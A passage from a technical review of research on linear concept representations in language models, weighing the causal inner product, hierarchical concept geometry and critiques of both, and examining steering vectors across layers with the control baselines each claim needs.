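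The table of inner products leads to the same conclusion. The projection matrix equals its own square, so if all whitened token vectors have about the same length, each token's squared cosines with the whole vocabulary add up to V/d. For LLaMA-2 this sum is 7.8, which leaves 6.8 after subtracting the token's cosine of 1 with itself. That remainder could be spread evenly, giving every other token a cosine of about 0.015 in absolute value, or it could come from 27 related tokens with a cosine of 0.5 each. If the vocabulary had only d + 1 tokens, the remainder would be 1/d, so no token could be close to another. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its remainder is about 124 and whitening constrains its cosines even less.

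The simplex is therefore only a guide to which angles a real model must have, but the formula for shared words is a valid baseline for a vocabulary of any size. The inner product of two average differences, averaged over all ways of reassigning the token vectors to the tokens, is proportional to f + s − c. Their average squared lengths are proportional to 2n₁ and 2n₂ in the same way, for any choice of inner product. Whitening reduces the random scatter around the effect of shared words but doesn't create that effect.

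### An inner product can't make everything orthogonal

No inner product is zero for every two different vectors, so Golechha and colleagues go too far when they write that the definition of a causal inner product would allow one. If a is nonzero, then a and 2a are different, but ⟨a, 2a⟩ = 2⟨a, a⟩, which is positive.

A weaker version of the objection is correct. The definition requires separable concepts to be orthogonal, but it allows other concepts to be orthogonal too. The concepts verb ⇒ third person and verb ⇒ "-ing" form are not separable, yet if their directions are not parallel, some inner product makes them orthogonal. So an inner product can satisfy the definition and still make related concepts look unrelated.

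Linear algebra forces some overlap. If a is the step from "accept" to "accepting" and b is the step from "accepting" to "accepted", then the step from "accept" to "accepted" is c = a + b. Since ⟨a, c⟩ + ⟨b, c⟩ = ⟨c, c⟩ > 0, c can't be orthogonal to both a and b under any inner product. So if the verb contrasts have stable directions, part of the verb block must appear in the table with or without whitening. A block that survives the control with separate word lists would be evidence that the directions exist, but not that Σ⁻¹ is the right inner product.

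### Five baselines

A tester can compare the real table of cosines with tables that lack some part of the supposed structure. Each baseline keeps different features of the real test, so each rules out a different explanation:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a clear difference from it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of random token pairs | Token vectors, Σ, length of each list | Chance overlap between arbitrary tokens |
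| Token vectors reassigned to tokens at random | The set of vectors, Σ, the word lists | Shared words, and the overall spread of the vectors |
| An untrained output matrix with its own Σ | The word lists, d and V | Anything the procedure produces without training |
| Σ with the same eigenvalues and random eigenvectors | Token vectors, the word lists | A benefit from uneven rescaling in any set of directions |
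| Words swapped among the concept lists | Token vectors, Σ, the pattern of repeated words | Shared words, and differences between ordinary words and the rest of the vocabulary |

Grouping the random pairs from the leave-one-out test into 27 lists of the original lengths would also give a chance baseline for the angles between concepts that share no words. This baseline could not explain the blocks, because random pairs rarely repeat a word.

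The simplest test of the blocks is to shuffle the rows of the output matrix, which reassigns the vectors among the words. A word that occurs in two lists gets the same wrong vector in both, so the shuffle keeps the effect of shared words but removes the effect of meaning. Shuffling is quick, so a tester can repeat it a thousand times and count how often the shuffled cosine is at least as large as the real one.

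An untrained matrix has less of the original structure than the reassigned vectors do. It has no clusters of related tokens, no shared direction for frequency and no untrained fragments far from the other tokens. Comparing the two separates the effects of the word lists from those of the trained vectors' overall arrangement. Golechha and colleagues report that random data give results similar to the published ones.

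*Concepts Whisper* replaced Σ's eigenvectors with random ones to test whether Σ helps transfer concepts from one language to another inside a network, and the real and random eigenvectors did equally well. This baseline is a poor test of orthogonality at the output layer. Σ⁻¹ makes random tokens overlap less than any other inner product does, so it should beat the version with random eigenvectors even on lists of unrelated words. The comparison is informative only if the advantage is larger for separable concepts than for those lists.

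Swapping words among the lists is the strictest control for the blocks. For example, every "accept" becomes "Vienna" and every "Vienna" becomes "accept", with the other words swapped the same way. This preserves the pattern of repeated words and the mix of common, whole words. A shuffle over all 32,000 tokens would replace that mix with fragments and pieces of code.

### Which results would favour each side

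Four measurements would bear most directly on the dispute:

| Measurement | Result that would favour Park and colleagues | Result that would favour their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping concepts, estimated from lists with no shared words | Cosines well above 0.05 in LLaMA-2 | Cosines near the chance level |
| The same concepts with the original lists, compared with swapped words | Larger overlaps in the real lists | Equally large overlaps |
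| Separable concepts with long lists, compared with random lists | Less scatter around zero than 1/√d | The same scatter |
| Separable concepts with a high plain cosine | A larger fall after whitening than for random lists with an equally high plain cosine | The same fall |

The first two measurements test whether the directions carry meaning, and the other two test whether Σ⁻¹ does anything for separable concepts that it doesn't do for arbitrary ones. The leave-one-out test found a direction for 26 of the 27 concepts, so I expect the overlaps to remain when the word lists are separate. The results for separable concepts are harder to predict, because the theory and chance both put their cosines near zero.

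A large cosine between separable concepts would be evidence against both sides. The overlap between capitalisation and three of the four language directions in LLaMA-2 is a likely example, since "king", "King", "roi" and "Roi" cover all four combinations of language and capitalisation. These overlaps are visible on the heatmap, where a cosine of 0.05 would hardly show, so they are probably larger than chance would produce. Golechha and colleagues' argument doesn't account for them unless the lists share words. If they arise because translation pairs often differ in capitalisation too, estimating the language directions only from pairs with the same capitalisation should remove them.

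## Extending the geometry to categories and hierarchies

The 2023 theory finds a concept's direction from counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ only in sex. It can't give "is an animal" a direction, because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. It also doesn't cover a choice among several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile. Park and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the theory to both cases and predicts that levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal. For example, the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

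### From word pairs to word sets

In the new theory, each attribute has a set of tokens. The set for mammal includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One attribute is *subordinate* to another if its set lies inside the other's, so mammal is subordinate to animal. The contrast dog ⇒ cat is subordinate to mammal because both of its values are mammals.

The 2023 definition of a steering direction requires that adding the direction leave separable concepts unchanged. This requirement is too weak for hierarchies. Animal and the contrast mammal ⇒ bird are not separable, because every mammal is an animal, so a vector that favoured both animals in general and mammals over birds would still count as the animal direction. The new definition also requires steering to leave subordinate concepts, such as mammal ⇒ bird, unchanged.

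The paper uses whitened coordinates, in which a concept's token direction and steering direction coincide. The whitened vector of token y is denoted g(y).

"Dog" and "robin" are both animals, so adding the animal vector ℓ must not change the log-odds between them. By the log-odds formula, ℓᵀg(dog) must therefore equal ℓᵀg(robin). The same holds for any two animals and for any two non-animals, while an animal must have a higher value of ℓᵀg than a non-animal. So ℓᵀg(y) has only two values across the vocabulary, and shifting the origin makes the lower one 0. If d attributes have linearly independent directions, one origin works for all of them.

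This result, Theorem 4 of the paper, gives a concept vector a length. Park and colleagues take the gap b between the two values along the unit direction and set the vector's length to b. Unlike directions without lengths, these vectors can be meaningfully added and subtracted.

For example, if all non-animals are at (0, 0), mammals at (2, 2) and birds at (2, −2), then the animal vector is (2, 0). Its dot product is 4 with every animal and 0 with everything else. The mammal vector is (2, 2), and its dot product is 8 with mammals and 0 with birds and non-animals. Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector leaves (0, 2), which is orthogonal to the animal vector.

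### Right angles and simplices

The right angle in this example follows from the definition. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. This contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding ℓ_animal must not change it, which in whitened coordinates means that the two vectors are orthogonal. The paper derives three related predictions:

- ℓ_animal is orthogonal to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.
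- ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant is orthogonal to ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal.
- Successive steps down a branch, such as ℓ_animal − ℓ_organism and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, are orthogonal to each other.

A category with several values becomes a *polytope*, a solid whose corners are the values' vectors. If the model can give the values any combination of probabilities, the polytope is a *simplex*: a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. Three values need a triangle because, if their vectors lay on one line, no movement along that line could raise the probability of the third value without changing the odds between the other two. The sides of a simplex needn't be equal.

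### Estimating a category's vector

The average of a category's token vectors is the obvious estimate, but the tokens may agree in some dimensions and scatter in others. Park and colleagues use a form of linear discriminant analysis, which favours the dimensions in which the tokens agree. With m as the average of the category's whitened token vectors and C as their covariance, the estimate is

ℓ_w = (uᵀm)u, where u = C⁻¹m / ‖C⁻¹m‖

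Suppose the average is (2, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 0.25 and 4. Then C⁻¹m is (8, 0.25), and the estimate is about (2.03, 0.06). The second coordinate shrinks almost to zero because it varies widely across the category's words.

Most categories have far fewer tokens than Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so C has no ordinary inverse. Park and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimate of C. They describe the resulting vector as similar to the plain average, although the words' projections onto it vary less.

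The main tests use English WordNet, which links groups of synonyms by "is a kind of" relations. They cover 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories in Gemma-2B, and noun categories in LLaMA-3-8B. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method handles only concepts with single-token names, so it can't represent Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

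### What the WordNet tests found

To check that a category has a vector, Park and colleagues estimated it from 70 per cent of the category's words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. On a scale where members should score 1 and non-members 0, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that words in a category share something in their vectors, since random vectors would not pass the test.

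They also steered with the difference between two parent categories, scaled to length 1, and measured the change in log-odds between words of the two parents and between words of two subcategories:

| Steering direction | Change between the parents | Subcategories | Change between the subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
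| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations over word pairs. The averages match the theory, but the spread for subcategories is close to the 1.41 expected for random word pairs. For a typical mammal and reptile, the shift of 1.2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.

The large changes between parents are also weaker evidence than they look, because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from the same words on which they measured the effect. If each parent had n unrelated whitened vectors, the procedure would still give a change of about √(2 · 2,048 / n), which is 14.3 for 20 words and 5.2 for 150. The table has no shuffled baseline, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from meaning.

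Sibling categories give clearer evidence. Mammal and bird should have similar vectors because both contain the animal vector. With the real token vectors, cosines followed distances in WordNet. With shuffled token vectors, siblings had cosines near zero.

This result fits the idea of a shared parent but conflicts with the exact theory. Birds are not mammals, so under Theorem 4 their inner product with the mammal vector is 0, the same as for tulips. If the bird vector is close to the average of the bird tokens, it should be orthogonal to the mammal vector, as (2, −2) is to (2, 2). A positive cosine implies that birds score higher on "mammal" than tulips do. This would barely affect the held-out test because few of its random words are birds.

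### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha and colleagues ran the published code, with its original settings, on emotion words, nonsense categories and an untrained output matrix. ChatGPT supplied the emotion words, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and the nonsense categories, which were five sets of about 100 unrelated objects each. Plots of the nonsense categories showed right angles and simplices like those for animals, and so did plots of the animal words with random token vectors.

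The clean simplices arise because each vector pulls its category's average towards itself, which the leave-one-out test was designed to avoid. With 100 unrelated whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions, each has a projection of about 4.5 onto the direction of their average, while other tokens scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A plot of the words used to estimate the categories therefore shows a separate cluster at each corner, even if the words in a category have nothing in common.

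To explain the right angles, Golechha and colleagues use six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are orthogonal and have length 1 after whitening. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". They divide the bleggs into three kinds with one member each, "lant" (a), "nant" (b) and "blip" (c).

They set ℓ_blegg = a + b + c, but this breaks the first relation, since ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1 − 3 = −2. With averages instead of sums, ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_rube = (d + e + f)/3, and the relations hold:

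- ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (ℓ_blegg − ℓ_rube) · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = (1/3 − 0) − (1/3 − 0) = 0

The averages also have the lengths that Theorem 4 requires. The inner product of ℓ_blegg with each blegg is 1/3, which is the squared length of ℓ_blegg, and its inner product with each rube is 0. The geometry therefore holds exactly even though the hierarchy is meaningless.

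The argument extends to any parent category of N words and child category containing n of them, if the token vectors are mutually orthogonal with squared length D. The parent's average has squared length D/N. Its inner product with the child's average is n · D/(nN), which is also D/N, so the parent's average is orthogonal to the child's average minus the parent's. Real token vectors are only nearly orthogonal, so the result is approximate. Park and colleagues give the same derivation in an appendix and attribute the orthogonality to "set inclusion".

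Part of the result doesn't require near-orthogonality. If a parent's children divide up all its words, the parent's average vector is the average of the children's average vectors, weighted by size. The differences between the children and the parent then cancel under the same weighting, so their inner products with the parent's vector average to exactly 0, whatever the vectors are. The test can only detect whether some children have a larger component along the parent's vector than others.

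### The split-data control

Kiho Park, the paper's first author, replied to the criticism in October 2024. He agreed that the original experiments did not have enough baselines and said a second version had added them. The published version contains the controls he described.

One control replaces each parent with a randomly chosen category, which moves the cosine far from zero. Park argued that this rules out high-dimensional geometry as the explanation. But the control is weak, because subtracting an unrelated parent gives a large negative cosine even when all the vectors are random. If vectors r and z are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between r and z − r is −0.71.

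One of the other controls shuffles the token vectors among the words, which keeps the set inclusion but removes the meaning. Another draws 70 per cent of each category's words independently, which breaks the set inclusion because a word can be in the sample for mammal but not in the sample for animal.

| Test | Real token vectors | Shuffled token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words on their category's vector | Near 1 | Near 0 |
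| Cosine between siblings | Follows distance in WordNet | Near 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child − parent, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, independent 70 per cent samples | Near 0 | Around −0.2 |

The third row supports the critics and weakens the paper's comparison between whitened and unwhitened vectors, in which parents were orthogonal to child − parent only after whitening. Park and colleagues ran this comparison on all the words, and meaningless vectors also pass that version of the test after whitening.

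The fourth row supports Park, and sampling explains its −0.2. Sampling leaves the inner product of the parent's and child's averages at about D/N but raises the parent's squared length to D/(0.7N), so the parent's inner product with child − parent is negative. For orthogonal word vectors, the cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.14 if it has a fifth.

However, the gap between the real and the shuffled vectors measures orthogonality only indirectly. Suppose a parent has 100 words, split equally between two children. If all the words share a component of length 10 and each child adds another of length 10 at right angles to it, the expected cosine rises from −0.24 to about −0.06. Most of this rise comes from the size of the shared components, which lengthen the vectors and make the same sampling error matter less. The held-out test had already shown that words in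 a category share a large component.

A simplex alone is not evidence of structure, because a few points in thousands of dimensions almost always form one. The orthogonality that comes from set inclusion is a result of averaging. The orthogonality that comes from meaning holds only in a modest form, where words in a category share a component and its subcategories have roughly equal amounts of it. This pattern is real, and the paper also reports it for verbs and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, but it falls far short of the claim that a hierarchy appears as right angles.

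### Joy and sadness

A plot by Golechha and colleagues appeared to show that sadness is orthogonal to the difference between sadness and joy. They objected that joy and sadness are opposites, so they should point in opposite directions.

Park replied that the plot used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, so nobody had estimated a vector for joy. He estimated one from the critics' word lists and got a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy. Neither pair is orthogonal, since even 0.22 is about ten times the typical chance value in Gemma-2B. The similarity between sadness and joy is consistent with their sharing a parent category, emotion.

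Whether opposites should have opposite vectors depends on what the vectors represent. "Is a joy word" and "is a sadness word" are separate features, and some contexts raise the probability of both. After "At the funeral she felt a strange mixture of", words for joy and for sadness are both more likely than words for furniture. According to Golechha and colleagues, Park and colleagues made a similar argument in an email exchange, saying that joy and sadness are causally separable, so their vectors need not be anti-correlated.

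The contrast sadness ⇒ joy has the vector ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness, and reversing the contrast negates the vector. This partly answers the critics' complaint that the geometry makes it impossible to steer in both directions. Because the sadness and joy vectors overlap, subtracting the sadness vector alone would also make joy words slightly less likely, so the text would become less emotional rather than joyful. To replace sadness with joy, one would add the difference instead.

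It is harder to settle whether joy and sadness are strictly separable. "Bittersweet" arguably has both attributes, but few single words do, so the answer depends on whether one such word is enough. Either way, strict separability would predict a cosine of 0, so 0.22 fits a shared parent better than it fits the authors' emailed defence.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Park and colleagues derive the hierarchy's geometry from the requirement that a concept vector change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a similar geometry from word counts. They extend Korchinski and colleagues' explanation of parallel differences.

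They assume that words closer together in the WordNet tree occur near each other more often than chance predicts. On English Wikipedia, a normalised measure of co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. For their example of a hierarchy of organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967·e^(−1.235k), where k is the number of links between two words. This gives 0.57 for neighbours such as bird and animal, 0.17 for siblings such as bird and fish, and 0.01 for bird and tree, four links apart.

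The dot products of word2vec's vectors approximate such a table of co-occurrences, so the table's eigenvectors give the directions in which the vectors vary. In a symmetrical tree, swapping the two branches below any word leaves the table unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove that each eigenvector can therefore be chosen either to depend only on a word's level in the tree or to contrast the two sides of one split. They also prove that a broader split's leading eigenvalue is at least as large as a narrower split's.

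For the seven words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish, the fitted curve gives these largest eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | What the direction separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | Nothing within the tree (all seven words have the same sign) |
| 2.71 | Plants from animals |
| 1.80 | Flower from tree |
| 1.80 | Bird from fish |

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many 15-word trees from WordNet. In both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma-2B's token vectors, the main directions of variation matched the theory much better than they did with shuffled labels. The match in Gemma appeared with and without whitening, so this part of the hierarchy doesn't depend on the causal inner product. They tested only nouns that are single Gemma tokens and excluded words with ambiguous meanings.

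They then repeated the parent–child test of Park and colleagues, with independent 70 per cent samples, on Gemma and on artificial vectors built from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were close to 0 in both cases, although not exactly 0 even for the noiseless artificial vectors. They conclude that the right angles need not come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their baseline assigns random parents, which moves the cosine away from 0 for unrelated vectors too, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Shuffling the vectors under the same sampling would have been a fairer comparison.

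The two accounts are largely compatible. Park and colleagues don't try to explain why linear representations exist, only what structure they must have if they do. Word counts offer a reason for them to exist, at least approximately. Siblings also co-occur more than unrelated words, which explains the positive cosine between them that the exact theory has trouble with. But because the statistics of the training text could produce this geometry on their own, we can't infer from right angles that a model uses the geometry to control its output. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that their theory applies directly only to word2vec-style vectors and does not describe how a transformer learns.

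### Categories as lists of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* criticises the 2025 theory for defining a category only by its members, and adds the attributes that those members share. For example, a bird can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle can also hunt.

Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its projection on the direction exceeds the threshold. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding the attribute "can hunt" to "bird" shrinks the region, which puts "eagle" inside "bird". The concepts then form a *lattice*, a hierarchy in which any two concepts have a most specific concept above them both and a most general one below them both.

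The paper proves that such a lattice exists, but we learn little about language models from the proof. Once the thresholds have produced a yes-or-no table of objects and attributes, a standard theorem guarantees a lattice for any such table, even one made from random vectors with arbitrary thresholds. The evidence therefore has to come from whether the lattice matches the real hierarchy.

In five areas of WordNet, GPT-4o proposed the attributes and labelled every object. Linear directions recovered these labels with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 70 to 83 per cent in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Random directions scored 45 to 50 per cent, and a method based on averages scored 50 to 68. Predicting which concept contains which was harder, and the best score was 77 per cent, for animals in LLaMA. For plants in Mistral, linear directions scored 57 per cent and the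 averages scored 61, although the paper describes its method as consistently better than the baselines.

These experiments represent each object by the average of the model's final internal vectors for its names, not by whitened token vectors. They therefore support the idea that attributes have linear directions, but they don't test the causal inner product or the predicted right angles. The labels for the model's concepts also come from another language model.

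Combining concepts works less well than the paper suggests. The concept below both "dog" and "wolf" should contain only things that are both, but the top results include "hound", "puppy" and "terrier", which are kinds of dog but not of wolf. For "cat" and "lion", the results include "kitten", "tiger" and "leopard". These lists look more like neighbours of the two words than members of both categories.

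## Applying the inner product to hidden layers

Most probing and steering happens in the middle layers of a network. A hidden vector h has as many entries as a token vector, so code can multiply it by Σ without an error. But the proofs cover only the context vector λ(x), because they start from the score λᵀγ, which hidden vectors from earlier layers don't enter directly. Park and colleagues say in their 2023 paper that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, and they leave extending the causal inner product to those layers for future work.

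### What happens between a hidden layer and the output

The remaining layers turn h into λ = f(h), where f includes attention, other non-linear steps and the final normalisation. A small change δ to h changes the context vector λ by about Jδ, where the *Jacobian* J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at h. The log-odds of y₁ over y₀ therefore change by about (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))ᵀJδ. The last-layer formula is the same but without J.

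In the four-word example, the sex direction is (2, 0), the language direction is (1, 1) and the last-layer steering direction for sex is (2, −2). Suppose that, for some input text, J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Adding (2, −2) to the hidden vector then changes λ by (0, −2). This leaves the log-odds of "queen" against "king" unchanged and lowers those of "roi" against "king" by 2, so the vector changes language instead of sex. The correct vector at this layer is (4, −2), which J turns into (2, −2). J generally differs between texts, so the correct vector does too.

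Σ could still be a fair approximation in late layers, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so part of any change reaches the last layer directly. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, argue that this running sum also links the coordinates of different layers, so the freedom to change coordinates at the output extends to every hidden layer, although normalisation inside real models rules out most such changes. But even with shared coordinates, a vector can have different effects at different layers, as the example shows. Yao and colleagues argue that moving a direction from one place in a network to another requires an explicit map, even if the vectors in both places have the same number of entries. For small changes, J is such a map.

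### Moving concepts between languages

In *Concepts Whisper* (2026), Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal tried to use Σ to carry concept directions from one language to another. The standard method, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that best matches two sets of points. They whitened the vectors first, applied the rotation Q and then undid the whitening:

v_target = Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(−1/2) v_source

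The experiment covered 17 open models and four language pairs (English–French, Spanish–German, French–German and French–Spanish), for 68 combinations. A control repeated the procedure using covariances with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.

| Covariance | Share of wins over plain rotation | Average gain | Share of wins without English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50.3% | 0.0009 | 49.2% |
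| Random eigenvectors | 51.0% | 0.0010 | 50.9% |

The real and random versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.95). The researchers conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from damping the high-variance directions, whichever directions those are. But win rates were near one half, so whitening had hardly any benefit.

The test also scaled its vectors by the wrong factor. They were final-layer activations, which behave like context vectors, but the formula multiplies them by Σ^(−1/2), the factor for token vectors, instead of Σ^(1/2). The experiment is therefore good evidence against this alignment method, but it did not test the geometry that Park and colleagues derived. Their theory also doesn't predict that a rotation can map a concept from one language to another.

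### Measuring where a concept lies

The researchers then used the eigenvectors from this test to examine whether concept vectors lie mostly in high-variance or low-variance directions of Σ. They ordered the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance. A vector's *energy* along an eigenvector is the share of its squared length in that direction, and *cumulative energy* is the running total of these shares. The researchers plotted cumulative energy against the running total of the variance. They call the signed area between this curve and the diagonal the *Gini deviation*.

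Suppose one direction has 90 per cent of the variance and another has 10 per cent. A vector that divides its energy in the same proportions has a Gini deviation of 0, and a vector entirely in the low-variance direction has −0.45. A random vector has about half its energy in each direction, which gives −0.20. The value for random vectors is negative whenever the variance is uneven, so zero is the wrong baseline for deciding whether concepts are concentrated in low-variance directions.

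For each of the 27 concepts from 2023, the researchers averaged the differences between the final-layer vectors that each model computed for the two words of a pair. The average Gini deviation was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.282. For random directions it ranged from −0.16 to −0.28. Concept directions lay further towards the low-variance end than random directions of the same length in 13 models, and the average gap was 0.082.

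Thirteen of the 17 models follow the pattern, including all nine from the Qwen family. Of the other eight, both Gemma 2 models, SmolLM2 and JetMoE follow it, while the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE do not. The result is therefore consistent among Qwen models but uncertain for other families.

*Concepts Whisper* reports two replications with methods that don't subtract one word's vector from another's. Features from sparse autoencoders had average Gini deviations of −0.19 to −0.28 in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Linear probes had deviations of −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. All these values are within the range for random directions, and the random baseline in Qwen2.5-3B was −0.175, close to the probes' −0.185. The replications make it less likely that subtraction causes the negative values, but they don't show that concepts differ from random directions.

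The researchers also varied the way they computed Σ. The table gives the mean Gini deviation of the activation directions over the 17 models:

| Vectors used for Σ | Without subtracting the mean | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of the languages compared | −0.275 | −0.288 |
| The same, weighted by token frequency | −0.350 | −0.367 |
| Output vectors of the whole vocabulary | −0.274 | −0.271 |
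| Input word vectors | −0.271 | −0.269 |

With the Σ that Park and colleagues use (the whole vocabulary with the mean subtracted), the deviation was significantly negative in 16 of the 17 models. With the other seven versions, it was significantly negative in all 17. But this comparison uses zero as the baseline. Weighting by frequency may make the variance more uneven, which would also lower the values for random directions, so the larger deviations in the second row don't necessarily mean that the concepts moved.

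### From the input layer to the last

The mean Gini deviation of concept directions was −0.009 at the input layer, −0.171 after the first layer, −0.295 halfway through the network and −0.277 at the end. The average concept value of −0.282 was 0.082 below the random one, so random directions average about −0.20. Concept directions therefore start well towards the high-variance end, are close to random after one layer and end up on the low-variance side.

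Concept differences between token vectors instead tend toward high-variance directions, as the earlier comparison with random pairs showed. Their mean Gini deviation was +0.09 in the 11 models where the researchers could compute it. The researchers call this contrast a *dual geometry* and suggest that the network rotates concepts into low-variance directions as it processes a text. Their layer-by-layer analysis describes this change but, as they acknowledge, doesn't show which part of the network causes it.

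The causal inner product predicts a contrast of this kind at the last layer. Suppose Σ has variances of 9 and 1. The token difference γ_W = (3, 1) then has 90 per cent of its energy in the high-variance direction and a Gini deviation of 0. The corresponding steering direction, Σ⁻¹γ_W = (1/3, 1), has only 10 per cent of its energy there and a deviation of −0.40. Dividing each component by its variance shifts energy towards the low-variance direction, so a concept can lie at opposite ends of the spectrum in the two spaces and still be consistent with the theory.

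This agreement only weakly supports the theory. The study doesn't compare its activation directions with Σ⁻¹γ_W, which would be the direct test. Its activations also come from reading a word, whereas γ_W concerns which word comes next. After reading "queen", a model predicts different continuations than after reading "king", but it does not necessarily predict another female word.

The Gini deviation also depends on the coordinates, since all directions have the same variance after whitening. The pattern is a property of the trained weights. It neither confirms nor refutes the original claim, which is about angles between differences of token vectors, because *Concepts Whisper* does not measure those angles.

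### Steering along strong and weak directions

To test whether the spectrum of Σ affects the model's behaviour, the researchers took two parts of each concept vector, one in the tenth of directions with the most variance and one in the tenth with the least. They added each part separately at four layers between 50 and 87 per cent of the network's depth and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on ten Wikipedia passages.

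They ran five models at six strengths. Strong steering ruined the output so badly that comparing the two parts was pointless. For example, one setting raised Mistral-7B's perplexity by 18,000 per cent with the high-variance part and 59,000 per cent with the other. They therefore kept only the 13 of 30 settings in which both increases stayed below 1,000 per cent. The high-variance part did significantly more damage in seven of these, spread over four models, and the low-variance part never did. The clearest setting for each model was:

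| Model | Strength | Perplexity rise, high-variance part | Perplexity rise, low-variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B (not significant) | 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The researchers chose the 1,000 per cent limit after seeing the results and did not correct the significance tests for the number of settings. They also did not establish whether the low-variance part still changes the concept as strongly. If it doesn't, it may do less damage only because its overall effect is weaker.

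The result suggests that directions of Σ keep some meaning in the second half of a network. It may not hold at the last layer, where Xu found that changes along the weakest directions altered predictions more than changes along random directions did. The two experiments use different comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the assumption that low-variance directions are harmless could hold at one layer and fail at another.

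The researchers suspect that high-variance directions carry more grammatical information. A part-of-speech probe did better on these directions than on low-variance ones in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The result was reversed for the two Qwen2.5 models on English text and for both models tested on Chinese text.

### Carrying the output geometry backwards

A change δ at a hidden layer produces a change Jδ at the last layer, so an inner product for context differences can be carried back through J. If the last layer uses sᵀΣt, the hidden layer should use sᵀ(JᵀΣJ)t. The concept's token direction becomes Jᵀγ_W, and when J is invertible the steering direction is

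(JᵀΣJ)⁻¹Jᵀγ_W = J⁻¹Σ⁻¹γ_W

For the four words this gives (4, −2), as required.

*FishBack* does this with the probability-weighted covariance Cov[γ | λ] in place of Σ, giving the *pullback* matrix G = JᵀCov[γ | λ]J. To test what happens without the conversion, an appendix compares three matrices for steering verb forms: the identity, the output-layer covariance used unchanged at the hidden layer, and G. All three methods use the same concept direction, Jᵀβ_W, and are compared at the same change in the concept.

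With the unchanged covariance, the median disturbance to unrelated predictions was 1.35 to 2.72 times as large as with G in GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times as large in Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B had too few comparable cases to draw a conclusion. Steering with the unchanged covariance also reached only 13 to 20 per cent of the targets in Qwen3-8B and 22 to 37 per cent in Llama-3-8B. In both larger models it barely changed the direction, which had a cosine of about 0.95 with Jᵀβ_W at the early and middle layers, so it did no better than the identity. In GPT-2 Small it changed the direction more, but the identity did better at three of four layers.

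This is the most direct evidence against using an output-layer inner product at hidden layers without converting it. The experiment didn't include Σ, but leaving out J is the same mistake for Σ as for the matrix it did include.

The pullback was no longer significantly better than the identity at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models. Each steering case in those models also takes a few hundred partial runs of the network. G depends on the text, and it is nearly zero in many directions, so researchers have to add a ridge before inverting it. Picozzi showed that the steering direction is the same in all coordinates if the ridge changes with them, but substantially different if the ridge is reset to the identity after each change.

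### Using the covariance of the activations

Another option is to replace the covariance of the token vectors with that of the hidden vectors themselves. This is what the *atomic inner product* of Hu and colleagues does in practice. Their theory assumes that each activation is a sum of a few basic vectors, called atoms, with coefficients that are never negative. They look for an inner product uᵀSv under which different atoms are orthogonal. If all atoms have the same length c and the atoms form a basis of the space, the columns d₁, d₂, … of a matrix D satisfy

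DᵀSD = c²I, and therefore S = c²(DDᵀ)⁻¹

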